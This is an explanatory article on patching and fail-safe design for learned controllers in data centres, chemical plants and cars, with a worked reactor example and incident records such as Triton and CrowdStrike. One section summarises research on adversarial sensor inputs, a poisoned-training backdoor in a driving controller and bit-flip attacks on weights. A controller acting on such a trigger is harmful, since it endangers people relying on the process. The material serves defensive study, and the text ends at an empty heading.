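# Security patching and fail-safe design for learned controllers in physical systems

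## What is a learned controller, and which of its parts get patched?

A learned controller is software that acts on a physical process and gets its behaviour from training, on recorded data or by trial and error, instead of from rules an engineer wrote. The process may be a distillation column, the cooling plant of a data centre or a moving car. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In industry, learned controllers are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

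Like any software, a learned controller can have flaws that an attacker could use, and its makers issue patches to fix them. A bad patch on an office computer usually wastes a few hours of someone's time, but when software controls a physical process, harm can come from leaving the flaw in place, installing a fix that changes how the equipment behaves, or switching the controller off to patch it. The size of each risk depends on which piece of software the patch changes and what that piece does for the process.

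### From the feedback loop to the neural network

Nearly all automatic control runs in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as temperature. The controller compares the measurement with the desired value, called the setpoint, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command, the process responds, and the sensor measures the response at its next reading. The loop repeats many times a second in a car and every few minutes in a building. A command that arrives late or overshoots affects the next measurement, so a controller poorly matched to the process can cause growing swings even if every component works.

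The commonest controller in industry is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loop. With e for the error, meaning the setpoint minus the measurement, its command u is

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the current error, the accumulated error, and the speed at which the error is changing. An engineer tunes three numbers and can check with textbook methods whether the loop will settle. However, one loop normally ties only one measurement to one actuator. In server rooms, each air-cooling unit typically has its own PID loops. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators tune these loops by hand and run them conservatively to prevent overheating. Because each loop regulates only its own unit, the loops cannot optimise the room as a whole.

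Zhan and colleagues replaced those loops with a single learned function, called a policy. About 80 numbers go in, mostly temperatures and the states of the cooling units. In a room with eleven units, 22 numbers come out: a fan speed and a valve opening for each. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise a score, the reward. Theirs was

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − ρT)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(L − ρL))

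where f is a fan speed, o a valve opening, T a temperature in the cold aisle in front of the servers, L the temperature of the air leaving a unit, and each ρ a safety threshold. The β's set how much each term counts, and r₀ only keeps the total positive. The fan speed enters as a cube because a fan's power consumption grows with the cube of its speed.

With temperatures in degrees, the temperature term ln(1 + exp(T − ρT)) is about 0.007 at five degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 5.0 at five degrees above it. This penalty rises steeply around the threshold but does not prevent the policy from crossing it. After training, the penalty remains only as a diffuse effect on the weights. An engineer can make a PID loop hold a lower temperature by typing in a new setpoint, but making this policy keep to a lower threshold requires retraining it or putting a separate limit around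 it.

### Where learned controllers run, and with how much authority

Deployed systems differ most in what happens to their output. With setpoint advice, the software suggests a setpoint and a person enters it. Under supervised control, the software writes the setpoints, conventional equipment carries them out, and operators watch and can take over. Under direct control, the learned output moves the valve, fan or steering.

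In 2016, Google introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, but operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Within two years, the company had moved to supervised AI control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based model that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends actions to the site, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before acting. Operators could leave AI control at any time and return to the on-site rules. Meta also uses a learned controller within a conventional building management system. According to *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024), a policy trained in a simulator has set the supply airflow in a pilot region since 2021, while the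 building management system controls the rest of the air handling. By August 2026, the company had extended the method to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet, according to *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (Meta, 2026).

Zhan and colleagues built a controller that directly operates fans and valves. During 2024 it ran for more than 2,000 hours in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator let it control four of the eleven units at first, then six, then all of them, and they report no breach of a safety limit. This is the best-documented case in this group, with a peer-reviewed study that compared 14 days under the new controller with 14 days under the old PID loops. However, several of the researchers came from the data-centre company Global Data Solutions, which also provided part of the funding.

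The longest record in the chemical industry is from a butadiene plant run by ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, because neither PID loops nor more advanced conventional control could hold the liquid level while making full use of waste heat. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, trained a policy on a simulator of the column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators first spent six months reviewing each recommendation and typing in those they accepted. The policy then took direct control, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic rules that block an action or stop equipment) still active. In early 2022 it ran the column for 35 days without a break. Yokogawa's *"A world's first"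 is now routine* reports that operators kept phoning a manager during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. After almost a year of further testing, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the policy, which used 40% less steam than manual control. In an article sponsored by Yokogawa, a manager at ENEOS says that by 2026 the policy had been in service for more than four years without problems in the model.

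Yokogawa (2025) reported a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated learned agents now directly control acid gas removal. According to the company, the agents work through the existing production control system so that its safety functions still apply. The company claims the process uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas), and says the evaluation is unfinished.

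Driverless cars have gone furthest with learned control, because nobody sits at the wheel. In the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a compact onboard model generates the trajectory and a separate layer verifies it, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports 200 million driverless miles. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report of roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 rides in California in September from state regulatory data. Unlike a chemical plant with one column and a control room, a fleet has thousands of moving cars that presumably run much the same software, so a flaw or a faulty fix would probably reach all of them.

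These cases are still exceptions. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, worked with seven partner bodies to list uses of AI in OT. Most of their examples are fault detection, maintenance forecasts and advice to operators, and they advise limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop.

Most of the published numbers concern energy. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings figures for cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted the most famous figure, Google's 40% from 2016, for a lack of peer review and reproducibility. The savings still matter for patching because they are roughly what an operator gives up while the learned controller is out of service. At Yokkaichi,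 a person would also have to go back to operating the two valves.

### An invented reactor, and the vocabulary of safety

Published accounts of these plants cover efficiency in much more detail than maintenance, so the example here is an invented plant, simple enough to follow a patch through. Feed flows steadily into a reactor, where the reaction gives off heat and coolant carries it away. A learned controller sets the coolant flow and holds the reactor at 180 °C. If cooling falls short, the mixture warms and the reaction speeds up, giving off still more heat, so a small shortfall can grow. A PID loop can also hold the temperature, but only with less feed and therefore lower output. A separate trip stops the feed if the reactor reaches 200 °C. The plant shuts down once a year for planned maintenance.

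Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It includes the vessel's temperature sensor and trip, but not the thickness of its wall. In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" only in this sense and distinguish it from security, the protection of information and information systems.

Availability is the share of its required running time that a system actually works. If the reactor is required to run for 8,000 hours a year and unplanned stops take up 80 of them, its availability is 99%. The planned shutdown does not lower availability, because the reactor is not required to run then. Maintenance staff therefore prefer to save their work, including patches, for the planned shutdown.

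A safe state is a condition in which the process can remain without causing harm. For the reactor, that means feed off and coolant flowing. Cutting all power would be a mistake because the hot charge in the vessel would have no way to shed its heat. Equipment is fail-safe if its design moves the process to a safe state when something fails. A standard example is a coolant valve with a spring that pushes it open when the control signal is lost. Fail-operational equipment keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced performance. A car at speed needs some fail-operational equipment because it has to keep steering until it finds somewhere to stop. The reactor can also keep operating if its learned controller fails, because the PID loop can keep running with less feed.

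The trip system is independent protection that stops the process when a measured limit is passed. It should have its own sensor, logic and means of closing the feed, so that no fault in the controller can disable it. Every trip reduces availability, and an unnecessary trip does so with no safety benefit. This conflict between safety and availability recurs in every decision about a patch.

### Five parts that can be updated

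Updating a learned controller can mean changing any of at least five parts: the weights, the software that runs them, the limits around the model, the fallback arrangement and the trip. Different people often change these parts on separate schedules.

New weights can change the controller's behaviour under any operating condition. An engineer who changes one rule in a conventional program can usually trace what depends on it, but each weight in a neural network affects many responses. Retraining to fix a fault at low load may therefore change the response at high load, where there was no known problem. When something that worked before an update fails after it, the failure is called a regression. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that changes to production can also degrade a model, so a controller may perform worse even if its weights stay the same.

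Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use at Yokkaichi after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. In a later case study, it reported that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may describe different shutdowns. The staff say they would roll back to the current model if its successor failed, which works only while the old weights still suit the plant.

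Ordinary security patches mostly apply one layer down, to the inference software (the programs that load the weights and do the arithmetic) and the operating system. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain that this layer is exposed because neural networks usually run on frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow on top of Linux. These are large bodies of code that rely on many third-party libraries, and their developers did not follow the programming practices used for safety-critical software. A patch here leaves the weights unchanged but can disturb timing. The frameworks and the graphics processors under them are designed for good average speed, and Nesti and colleagues point out that the delay before individual results may vary widely. Suppose that after an upset the invented reactor warms by one degree every ten seconds,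 and a patched library occasionally delays the coolant command by thirty seconds. Each delay uses up three of the twenty degrees between normal running and the trip. A test that compares only the outputs before and after the patch would miss these delays.

The limits around the model are the easiest part to change, which makes them a tempting quick fix. Someone who fears that an attacker could hijack the reactor's controller might block it from moving the coolant valve outside a range of 30% to 80%. That caps the damage from a malicious command, but it also leaves the reactor short of cooling on a hot afternoon when the valve needs to be at 85%. Loosening a limit lets the model operate in conditions that its training may hardly have covered. Google started with a narrow operating range, which gave up some energy savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Limits can also exist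 in more than one copy, as in Google's system, which had one set beside the model in the cloud and another on site. If an update widens only the cloud copy, the on-site system will reject commands that the model's own checks allow.

The fallback controller is a simpler, better understood controller that takes over from the learned one, and the safety monitor decides which of them is in charge. They count as one item here because a change to either can make the other inadequate. The monitor has to switch while the process is still in the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the fallback controller can return it to safe operation. For example, suppose the reactor's PID loop can recover from temperatures up to 190 °C and the monitor switches at 188 °C. If a technician retunes the loop for smoother running, and it then reacts more slowly and can recover only from temperatures up to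 186 °C, the monitor's unchanged 188 °C threshold is too high.

Nesti and colleagues keep this pair apart from the neural network's software. The two sides share a chip but run in separate compartments under a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides up the hardware. Staff should therefore be able to patch the Linux side while the safe side keeps running. A patch to the hypervisor lacks this protection because both compartments run on it. Dividing the chip this way also doesn't guarantee that the monitor is simple. Waymo (2026) describes the layer that checks its cars' trajectories as a separate AI-based system, which would have its own weights and be as exposed to regressions as the model it checks.

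The trip system changes least often and has the least software, sometimes none. The effects of changing its threshold are easy to predict. At 190 °C the reactor's trip would fire on upsets that the controller could have handled, and at 210 °C there would be less time to stop a runaway. The larger worry is that the trip may be out of action while a technician updates its logic, so the reactor has to stop or run for a while without its last protection. Afterwards somebody has to prove that the trip still works. A full test closes the feed valve and halts production, so in this plant it waits for the annual shutdown.

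## What harm have unpatched flaws and faulty patches done?

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia planted malicious software, now called Triton, in the safety controllers that ran the trip system, the part of a plant that people change least. Triton is the most serious publicly recorded attack on flawed or exposed control equipment. Updates have also broken working systems, but the record of those cases is less complete. Almost all the equipment in both records is conventional, so any lessons for learned controllers must be drawn by analogy.

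### Triton and a flaw with no patch

The intruders began on the company's office network. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), an analysis for the research organisation MITRE, relays a finding that the intruders spent at least a year there before they reached the safety controllers. They crossed into the plant's control network and then into the safety network, which the owner had not properly separated from the rest. They targeted one model of Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Its firmware, the software built into the device, had a previously unknown flaw, which the malware used to rewrite the firmware in the controller's memory. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), the official American advisory, an attacker could use the flaw to feed the safety system false information, shut it down or take control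 of it.

The Triton malware failed because of its own bugs. In August 2017 several of the safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant went automatically to its safe state, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The plant lost production but suffered no physical damage. The people who supported the safety system did not recognise the failures as an attack, and the owner called in security specialists only after several failures. The plant's recovery time is not public, and Jeffries and colleagues presume this is because of non-disclosure agreements.

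Patching could not have prevented this attack because no patch existed yet. Schneider Electric disclosed the flaw in late 2017 and released a corrected version in June 2018, ten months after the shutdown. In 2022 the FBI warned that plants were still using the older versions. Less exposure would probably have stopped the attack at several points. A properly isolated safety network would have blocked the route in. The physical key switch on the controllers, which should be in the programming position only while an engineer is making a change, might have blocked it too.

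A disabled trip does no harm by itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relayed ICS-CERT's explanation that safety systems do not control the process directly, so a degraded one will not disrupt a process that is running normally. In the invented reactor, someone could disable the 200 °C trip and the temperature would stay at 180 °C for months, with the plant appearing normal. Damage would occur only when cooling fell short or the same attacker also closed the coolant valve.

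### Water valves, pumps and missing passwords

Most attacks on control equipment need much less skill than Triton did. In October 2025, a pro-Russian group got into a Canadian municipal water system through the internet and changed the controls of its pressure valves. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's first alert, *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025), reported degraded service for the community. Its later bulletin, *Non-state activity targeting Canadian operational technology*, describes the impact on water delivery as minor. Neither gives a recovery time. Intruders also changed the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo that month. This could have become dangerous if nobody had noticed, but the Centre later found no evidence of damage.

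The bulletin does not explain how the group got into the water system. It attributes such attacks to outdated or badly configured remote-access software, weak or default passwords, and logins without two-factor authentication. A patch would have helped only if the group got in through outdated software. Taking the system off the open internet would have blocked all of these routes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security calls this the most effective defence and considers many other controls insufficient while the equipment remains reachable.

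Attackers caused wider disruption in July 2026, when they reached programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, at water utilities in at least seven US states. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the attackers changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords, so operators could no longer see or command the equipment. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA counted over 100 targeted water systems and said some utilities had to tell residents to boil their water, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026).

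Recovery depended on backups and on whether staff could run the sites by hand. In Braham, Minnesota, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). Residents noticed nothing because the town's water tower usually holds two days' supply. Staff in Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them from the mobile network and ran the sites manually.

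In March 2026, a ransomware attack disabled the supervisory system that operators use to monitor the water plant in Minot, North Dakota. Operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours, and the city needed more than two weeks to set up a new server, according to the National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026). The attack did not affect water supply or quality. The article does not identify how the attackers got in, so it is unclear from it whether a patch would have helped.

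Another campaign came closer to achieving what Triton's makers wanted. Since at least March 2026, hackers whom American agencies link to Iran have used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to misconfigured PLCs over the internet. They copied the control programs, then changed or deleted parts of them. According to the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter unsafe conditions without warning to operators. At one site, the altered program kept the normal downstream functions running while overriding the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but give no recovery times. A security patch may not stop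 software from accepting commands from anyone who connects, because its makers designed it to work that way.

The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) describes preparation for attacks. Intruders scan for exposed controllers and use AI to write scripts that pass for ordinary monitoring tools and can read and write a controller's memory. The agencies list equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences but report no cases of either. Patching would matter more here than in the water attacks, because some of the scripts exploit known flaws for which Siemens has published fixes or workarounds, though others rely on default logins. The agencies advise owners to apply critical patches as soon as possible after testing them and to block the controllers' communication port at the outer firewall.

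Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a post by a consultancy that sells security services, argues from the 2026 evidence that exposed devices are a bigger problem than unpatched ones. It cites a count by the scanning company Censys of 134,000 industrial control hosts exposed to the internet. The cases here mostly fit that argument. But Paul Shaver of the security firm Mandiant, in CityNews' *Canada's Cyber Centre warns of hacktivists targeting water, energy systems* (2025), puts unpatched, publicly known flaws in internet-facing devices first among pro-Russian hacktivists' usual ways in, ahead of weak configuration and default passwords. The devices he describes are both unpatched and exposed, so fixing either problem could have kept the intruder out.

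### Flaws that come with the neural network

A learned controller is on the same networks as a PLC and is protected by the same passwords, so all of these attacks could reach it too. It also has weaknesses of its own, and an ordinary security patch fixes only some of them.

False sensor readings can make a neural network controller perform badly. They also affect a PID loop, but in a way an engineer can work out beforehand. If a reactor's temperature sensor reads two degrees low, the loop will settle with the reactor two degrees too hot. A neural network combines many readings at once, so small errors chosen to push its output in the same direction can have a much larger effect than random errors of the same size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this on simulated walking robots, among other tasks, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.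 They altered only the controller's readings of the robots' positions and speeds, each within a narrow bound. Controllers trained in the usual way lost much of their score. Others did considerably better after training that penalised large changes in output for small changes in input.

Those attacks assumed an opponent who knew the network's weights and could alter all its inputs at every step. In a plant, someone with that much access could often command the valve directly, so the experiment probably overstates the extra danger there. Inputs are easier to alter on a road, where anyone can change what a camera sees. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that a few small stickers on the ground had led a Tesla on Autopilot to steer towards the oncoming lane during a test. Tesla replied that a driver could take over at any time, but that response would not apply to a driverless car.

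Attackers can also poison the training data. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, trained a simulated car to smooth out traffic jams on a circular road. They then added training examples that taught it to behave badly when the surrounding cars had a particular combination of positions and speeds. In ordinary traffic, the altered controller scored at most 1% less than the clean one. When the chosen combination appeared, it either caused a jam or accelerated into the car in front. It would very likely have passed an acceptance test that measured only normal driving. Updating the surrounding software would not have fixed the fault, which was in the weights.

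An attacker who can write to the file of weights can corrupt a controller without touching its training data. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) searched for the most damaging changes to an image-recognition network with 93 million bits of weights. Changing 13 of those bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while changing 100 at random lowered it by less than one percentage point. The network was not a controller, and a safety monitor has a good chance of catching an attack that wrecks the output completely. A smaller change that wastes steam or wears out a valve would be harder to notice. Digital signatures and checksums guard against tampering in storage by revealing whether a file differs from the approved version. They do not protect against poisoned training data, because the approved version is then already bad.

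Bugs in the inference software are the most familiar of the four problems. In April 2025, the developers of PyTorch disclosed that opening a malicious weights file could run an attacker's code on the computer, even with a setting meant to prevent that. Version 2.6 fixed the bug. A plant on an older version can fix this conventional security flaw by upgrading, but the upgrade could change the controller's timing.

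No real attack on a learned controller in a plant appears to be publicly documented. In the Siemens advisory, the attackers use AI, but the controllers they are studying are conventional. Because so few learned controllers are in service, the lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that they are safe. Attacks would also be hard to detect, since an odd command from a learned controller may not look suspicious. Triton's victim first mistook repeated shutdowns for ordinary faults, and the controller at Yokkaichi puzzled its operators even when it was working properly.

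### Updates that broke working systems

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) recounts an anecdote about a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The change needed only simple edits to the control program, but the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the process completely and cost thousands of dollars in downtime. The line manager refused to try again, so the plant never got the improvement. The story gives no name or date and can't be checked, but it describes how one bad update can put people off later good ones, a harm that incident lists leave out.

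The Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia is a better-documented case. On 7 March 2008 an engineer installed an update on one computer in the plant's business network. The *Washington Post* reported that June that the computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and that the update was meant to synchronise data between the two. When the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system, which the engineer had not known could happen. Safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the cooling water and shut down Unit 2 for 48 hours. The plant's operator said that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that nobody was in danger.

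The update at Hatch did harm partly because data could flow from the business network into the control network. The Triton attackers exploited the same kind of connection nine years later. A link that only carried data out of the control network would have kept the bad reset from reaching the reactor's controls, whatever was wrong with the update.

Unlike Hatch's update, the patches for Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors that let one program read another's memory, were security fixes. Microsoft released its Windows patches in January 2018, and the industrial software supplier Wonderware soon warned that one of them made its Historian, a program that records plant data, unstable. Later that month, Intel told customers to stop installing its fix for a related flaw because some machines were restarting unexpectedly. Owners who had followed the standard advice and patched at once were worse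 off for a while than those who had waited. These problems had no widely reported physical effect. However, if a computer running a learned controller restarted unexpectedly, the fallback controller, if there was one, would have to take over the process immediately.

The largest failure came from security software. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a small file describing new signs of attack. According to the company's own analysis, the file made its program check 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checks failed to catch the error because they also had a bug.

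CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not receive a corrected file over the network and somebody had to repair each one by hand. About ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that roughly 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Hospitals postponed procedures, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Spare computers did not help if they had received the same file. Sha and colleagues had pointed out three decades earlier that running identical software on several machines offers no protection against a mistake in the software.

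In October 2025 Jeep sent a faulty over-the-air update to some of its Wrangler 4xe hybrids, and Ars Technica reported that cars then lost drive power. The update installed normally, and the failure came later, during driving. Some owners were near home at low speed, but others said it happened on the highway. Jeep withdrew the update and sent out a fix within days. Until then, it advised owners who had installed the update to avoid the hybrid and electric modes. Losing power in fast traffic may put a car in more danger than it was in before, whereas an unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money. Because the failure was delayed, a check that the vehicle started and drove normally after installation could have missed the fault.

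### How often do patches fail?

There is no reliable estimate of how often patches to control systems fail, and no estimate at all for learned controllers. The best figures come from general software. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, studied fixes in several hundred open-source projects. They estimated that nearly 5% of security fixes harmed the software in some way and that 7% did not completely fix the flaw. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, studied post-release fixes to four large operating systems. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled were wrong and affected users.

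The figures differ because the studies counted different things. Yin and colleagues included every kind of bug, and some of the fixes they counted as faulty merely left the problem unsolved. Two of their other results seem relevant to control. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which simultaneous tasks run, were wrong 39% of the time. Of all the wrong fixes, 27% came from developers who had never worked on the affected files, a situation much like the factory's after its technician left.

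Eric Byres, a specialist in control-system security, quoted an ICS-CERT official as saying that 60% of the control-system patches the agency saw in 2011 failed to fix the reported flaw. This figure does not measure how often patches stopped a plant. It is also second-hand and fifteen years old, and suppliers have presumably improved since then.

If a plant saves twenty patches for its annual shutdown, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing trouble, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Nobody has shown that the open-source rate applies to plant equipment, and most of the trouble would be minor. Still, a plant manager can reasonably expect something to go wrong after a big round of patching.

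### The two records side by side

| Case | Physical effect | Time to recover | What would probably have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triton, 2017 | Plant shut down, production lost | Not public | Isolated safety network; no patch existed |
| Canadian water system, 2025 | Minor loss of service | Not public | Removal from the internet; a patch only if outdated software was the way in |
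| US water utilities, July 2026 | Pressure loss, flooding | 90 minutes in Braham | Removal from the internet, passwords |
| Siemens S7 activity, 2026 | None reported | Does not apply | Patches for known flaws; removal from the internet for the rest |
| Hatch, 2008 | Reactor shut down | 48 hours | One-way link between networks |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Flights and medical procedures cancelled | Hours to about ten days | Better checks, release in stages |
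| Jeep, 2025 | Loss of drive power on the road | Days | Longer driving tests, release in stages |

Counting rows would be misleading, because these cases became public for very different reasons. Governments publicise attacks to warn other owners, and CrowdStrike and Jeep could hardly have hidden failures that their customers were describing online. A chemical plant that loses a day's production to a bad patch has no obvious reason to tell anyone. Even in the Triton attack, no outside party has confidently identified the victim. I expect the record of faulty updates to be less complete than the record of attacks, though there is no way to measure the gap.

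A patch that stops an attack leaves no incident to record, so a list of incidents will always make patching look less useful than it is. There is also no count of the unpatched controllers that nobody attacked or the updates that went smoothly. Without those totals, the record can't show whether an unpatched flaw or a new patch is more likely to cause harm in a given year.

In most of the attacks whose entry point is known, reducing exposure would have worked whether or not a patch existed, and at Hatch it would also have contained a faulty update. Uniform systems made both attacks and faulty updates worse. CrowdStrike's file crashed millions of machines because they all ran the same program, and the FBI and EPA suspect that similar network set-ups from outside suppliers may have helped the water attackers repeat their success. A driverless fleet would have the same weakness.

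Unpatched flaws and faulty patches also differ in their worst plausible outcomes. Triton could have killed people by removing a plant's last protection, and the attackers who disabled alarm logic in 2026 were working towards something similar. Hatch's faulty update caused a safe but expensive stop. Where stopping is safe, this difference favours patching, but stopping was not safe for the Jeep drivers on the highway.

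For learned controllers, the largest gap in the evidence concerns faulty updates, since none of these failures involved new weights. A retrained model that handles most conditions well but one badly would probably fail less visibly than CrowdStrike's file, and an operator might attribute the result to the weather or a worn valve. Such regressions may already have happened in working plants without anyone outside hearing of them.

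## Is it safe to switch the controller off?

Switching off a learned controller is safe if something else can run the process, or if the process can reach a safe state before it harms anyone. When a faulty update shut down Unit 2 at Hatch, the plant lost two days' production, but a Jeep that loses power in fast traffic can be hit before it gets off the road. Whether either condition holds depends more on what the process does without commands, and how quickly, than on the software.

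A process can keep running after its learned controller is switched off. If the software only suggests setpoints, a person goes back to choosing them. Google's data center operators could return to the on-site rules while the cooling kept running. Switching off is harder to do safely when the learned controller moves the valve or the steering directly and nothing is ready to replace it.

### Six processes without their controller

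Engineers call the time between a failure and the harm it would cause, if nothing intervened, the process safety time. Moving to a safe state works only if

detection time + response time + time to reach the safe state < process safety time

A machine tool usually meets this condition easily, because the danger ends when the moving parts stop. But cutting the power immediately can leave a heavy spindle coasting with no motor to brake it. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore includes a controlled stop, in which the drives keep their power until the machine is at rest.

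A car at 110 km/h covers about 31 metres every second. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs six seconds and 93 metres to stop, and longer to reach the hard shoulder. The steering, the brakes and enough sensing to find a place to stop have to work throughout. An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away if it is over an ocean. Its pilots can switch off the autopilot in calm cruise, but they or another system must take over immediately.

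An insulin pump can harm its user by delivering too little insulin or too much. Pumps deliver fast-acting insulin, so a person with type 1 diabetes whose pump stops has little in reserve and can become dangerously ill within hours. Too much insulin is dangerous sooner, and a dose can't be removed once it has been delivered. Pausing delivery is the right response to falling blood sugar, but only temporarily. Automated pumps that lose their glucose sensor commonly return to a preset delivery rate.

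A power grid cannot be safely switched off as a whole. Generation has to match consumption continuously, and operators can at most disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. On 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of the first large losses of generation. Spain's grid operator did not finish restoring the transmission network until about 4 a.m. the next day.

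The times below are rough, except for the reactor's, which come from the worked example that follows.

| Process | Safe state | Time available | What must keep working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine tool | At rest, with raised parts held in place | Seconds or less | Brakes |
| Invented reactor | Feed off, coolant flowing | Ten minutes until the trip acts | Coolant supply, temperature sensor, trip |
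| Car in traffic | Stopped out of the traffic | Seconds | Steering, brakes, some sensing |
| Aircraft | On the ground | Seconds to regain control, up to hours to land | Flight controls, instruments |
| Insulin pump | No lasting one; a preset rate or injections | Hours without insulin, less after an overdose | Basic delivery, alarms |
| Power grid | None for the whole grid | Seconds | Balance of supply and demand, protection equipment |

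Fail-safe design suits the machine tool, and it suits the reactor as long as the coolant flows. The other four systems need to be fail-operational, at least for a while.

### Ten minutes in the reactor

Suppose the learned controller in the invented reactor fails with the coolant valve too far closed, and the temperature climbs from 180 °C at 2 °C a minute. The trip stops the feed at 200 °C, ten minutes later. The PID loop can keep the plant running only if it takes over by 190 °C, which the reactor reaches after five minutes. A monitor that switches to the PID loop at 188 °C does so after four minutes, with one minute to spare.

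Without an automatic monitor, an operator has to notice the temperature rise, check it against another sensor, and work out whether the controller or the coolant supply has failed. Once the PID loop takes over, it has to open the coolant valve far enough to reverse the rise. It can hold the reactor at 180 °C only with less feed, and a single loop normally moves only one actuator, so the operator or a separate rule must also cut the feed. If the coolant pump has stopped, no coolant will flow when the PID loop opens the valve, so the operator should stop the feed at once and start a backup supply, if the plant has one.

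Ten minutes is also optimistic, because the reaction speeds up as the mixture warms. If the rate of warming doubles with every 10 °C, the temperature T follows

dT/dt = 2 · 2^((T − 180)/10) degrees per minute

and the reactor reaches 190 °C after 3.6 minutes and 200 °C after 5.4. The monitor's one spare minute shrinks to about half a minute.

The trip stops the feed, but the danger remains because the material already in the vessel keeps reacting and giving off heat. A spring can open the coolant valve without power or a signal, but it can't make coolant flow if the pump has stopped. The trip threshold therefore has to be low enough for the remaining cooling to absorb the heat of a full vessel.

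A planned switch-off is much easier. Staff can lower the feed, transfer control to the PID loop while the temperature is steady, and watch it for an hour before switching off the learned controller. Switching it off during an upset could cause a trip, so whether it is safe depends on when it is done.

### Stopping and restarting a plant

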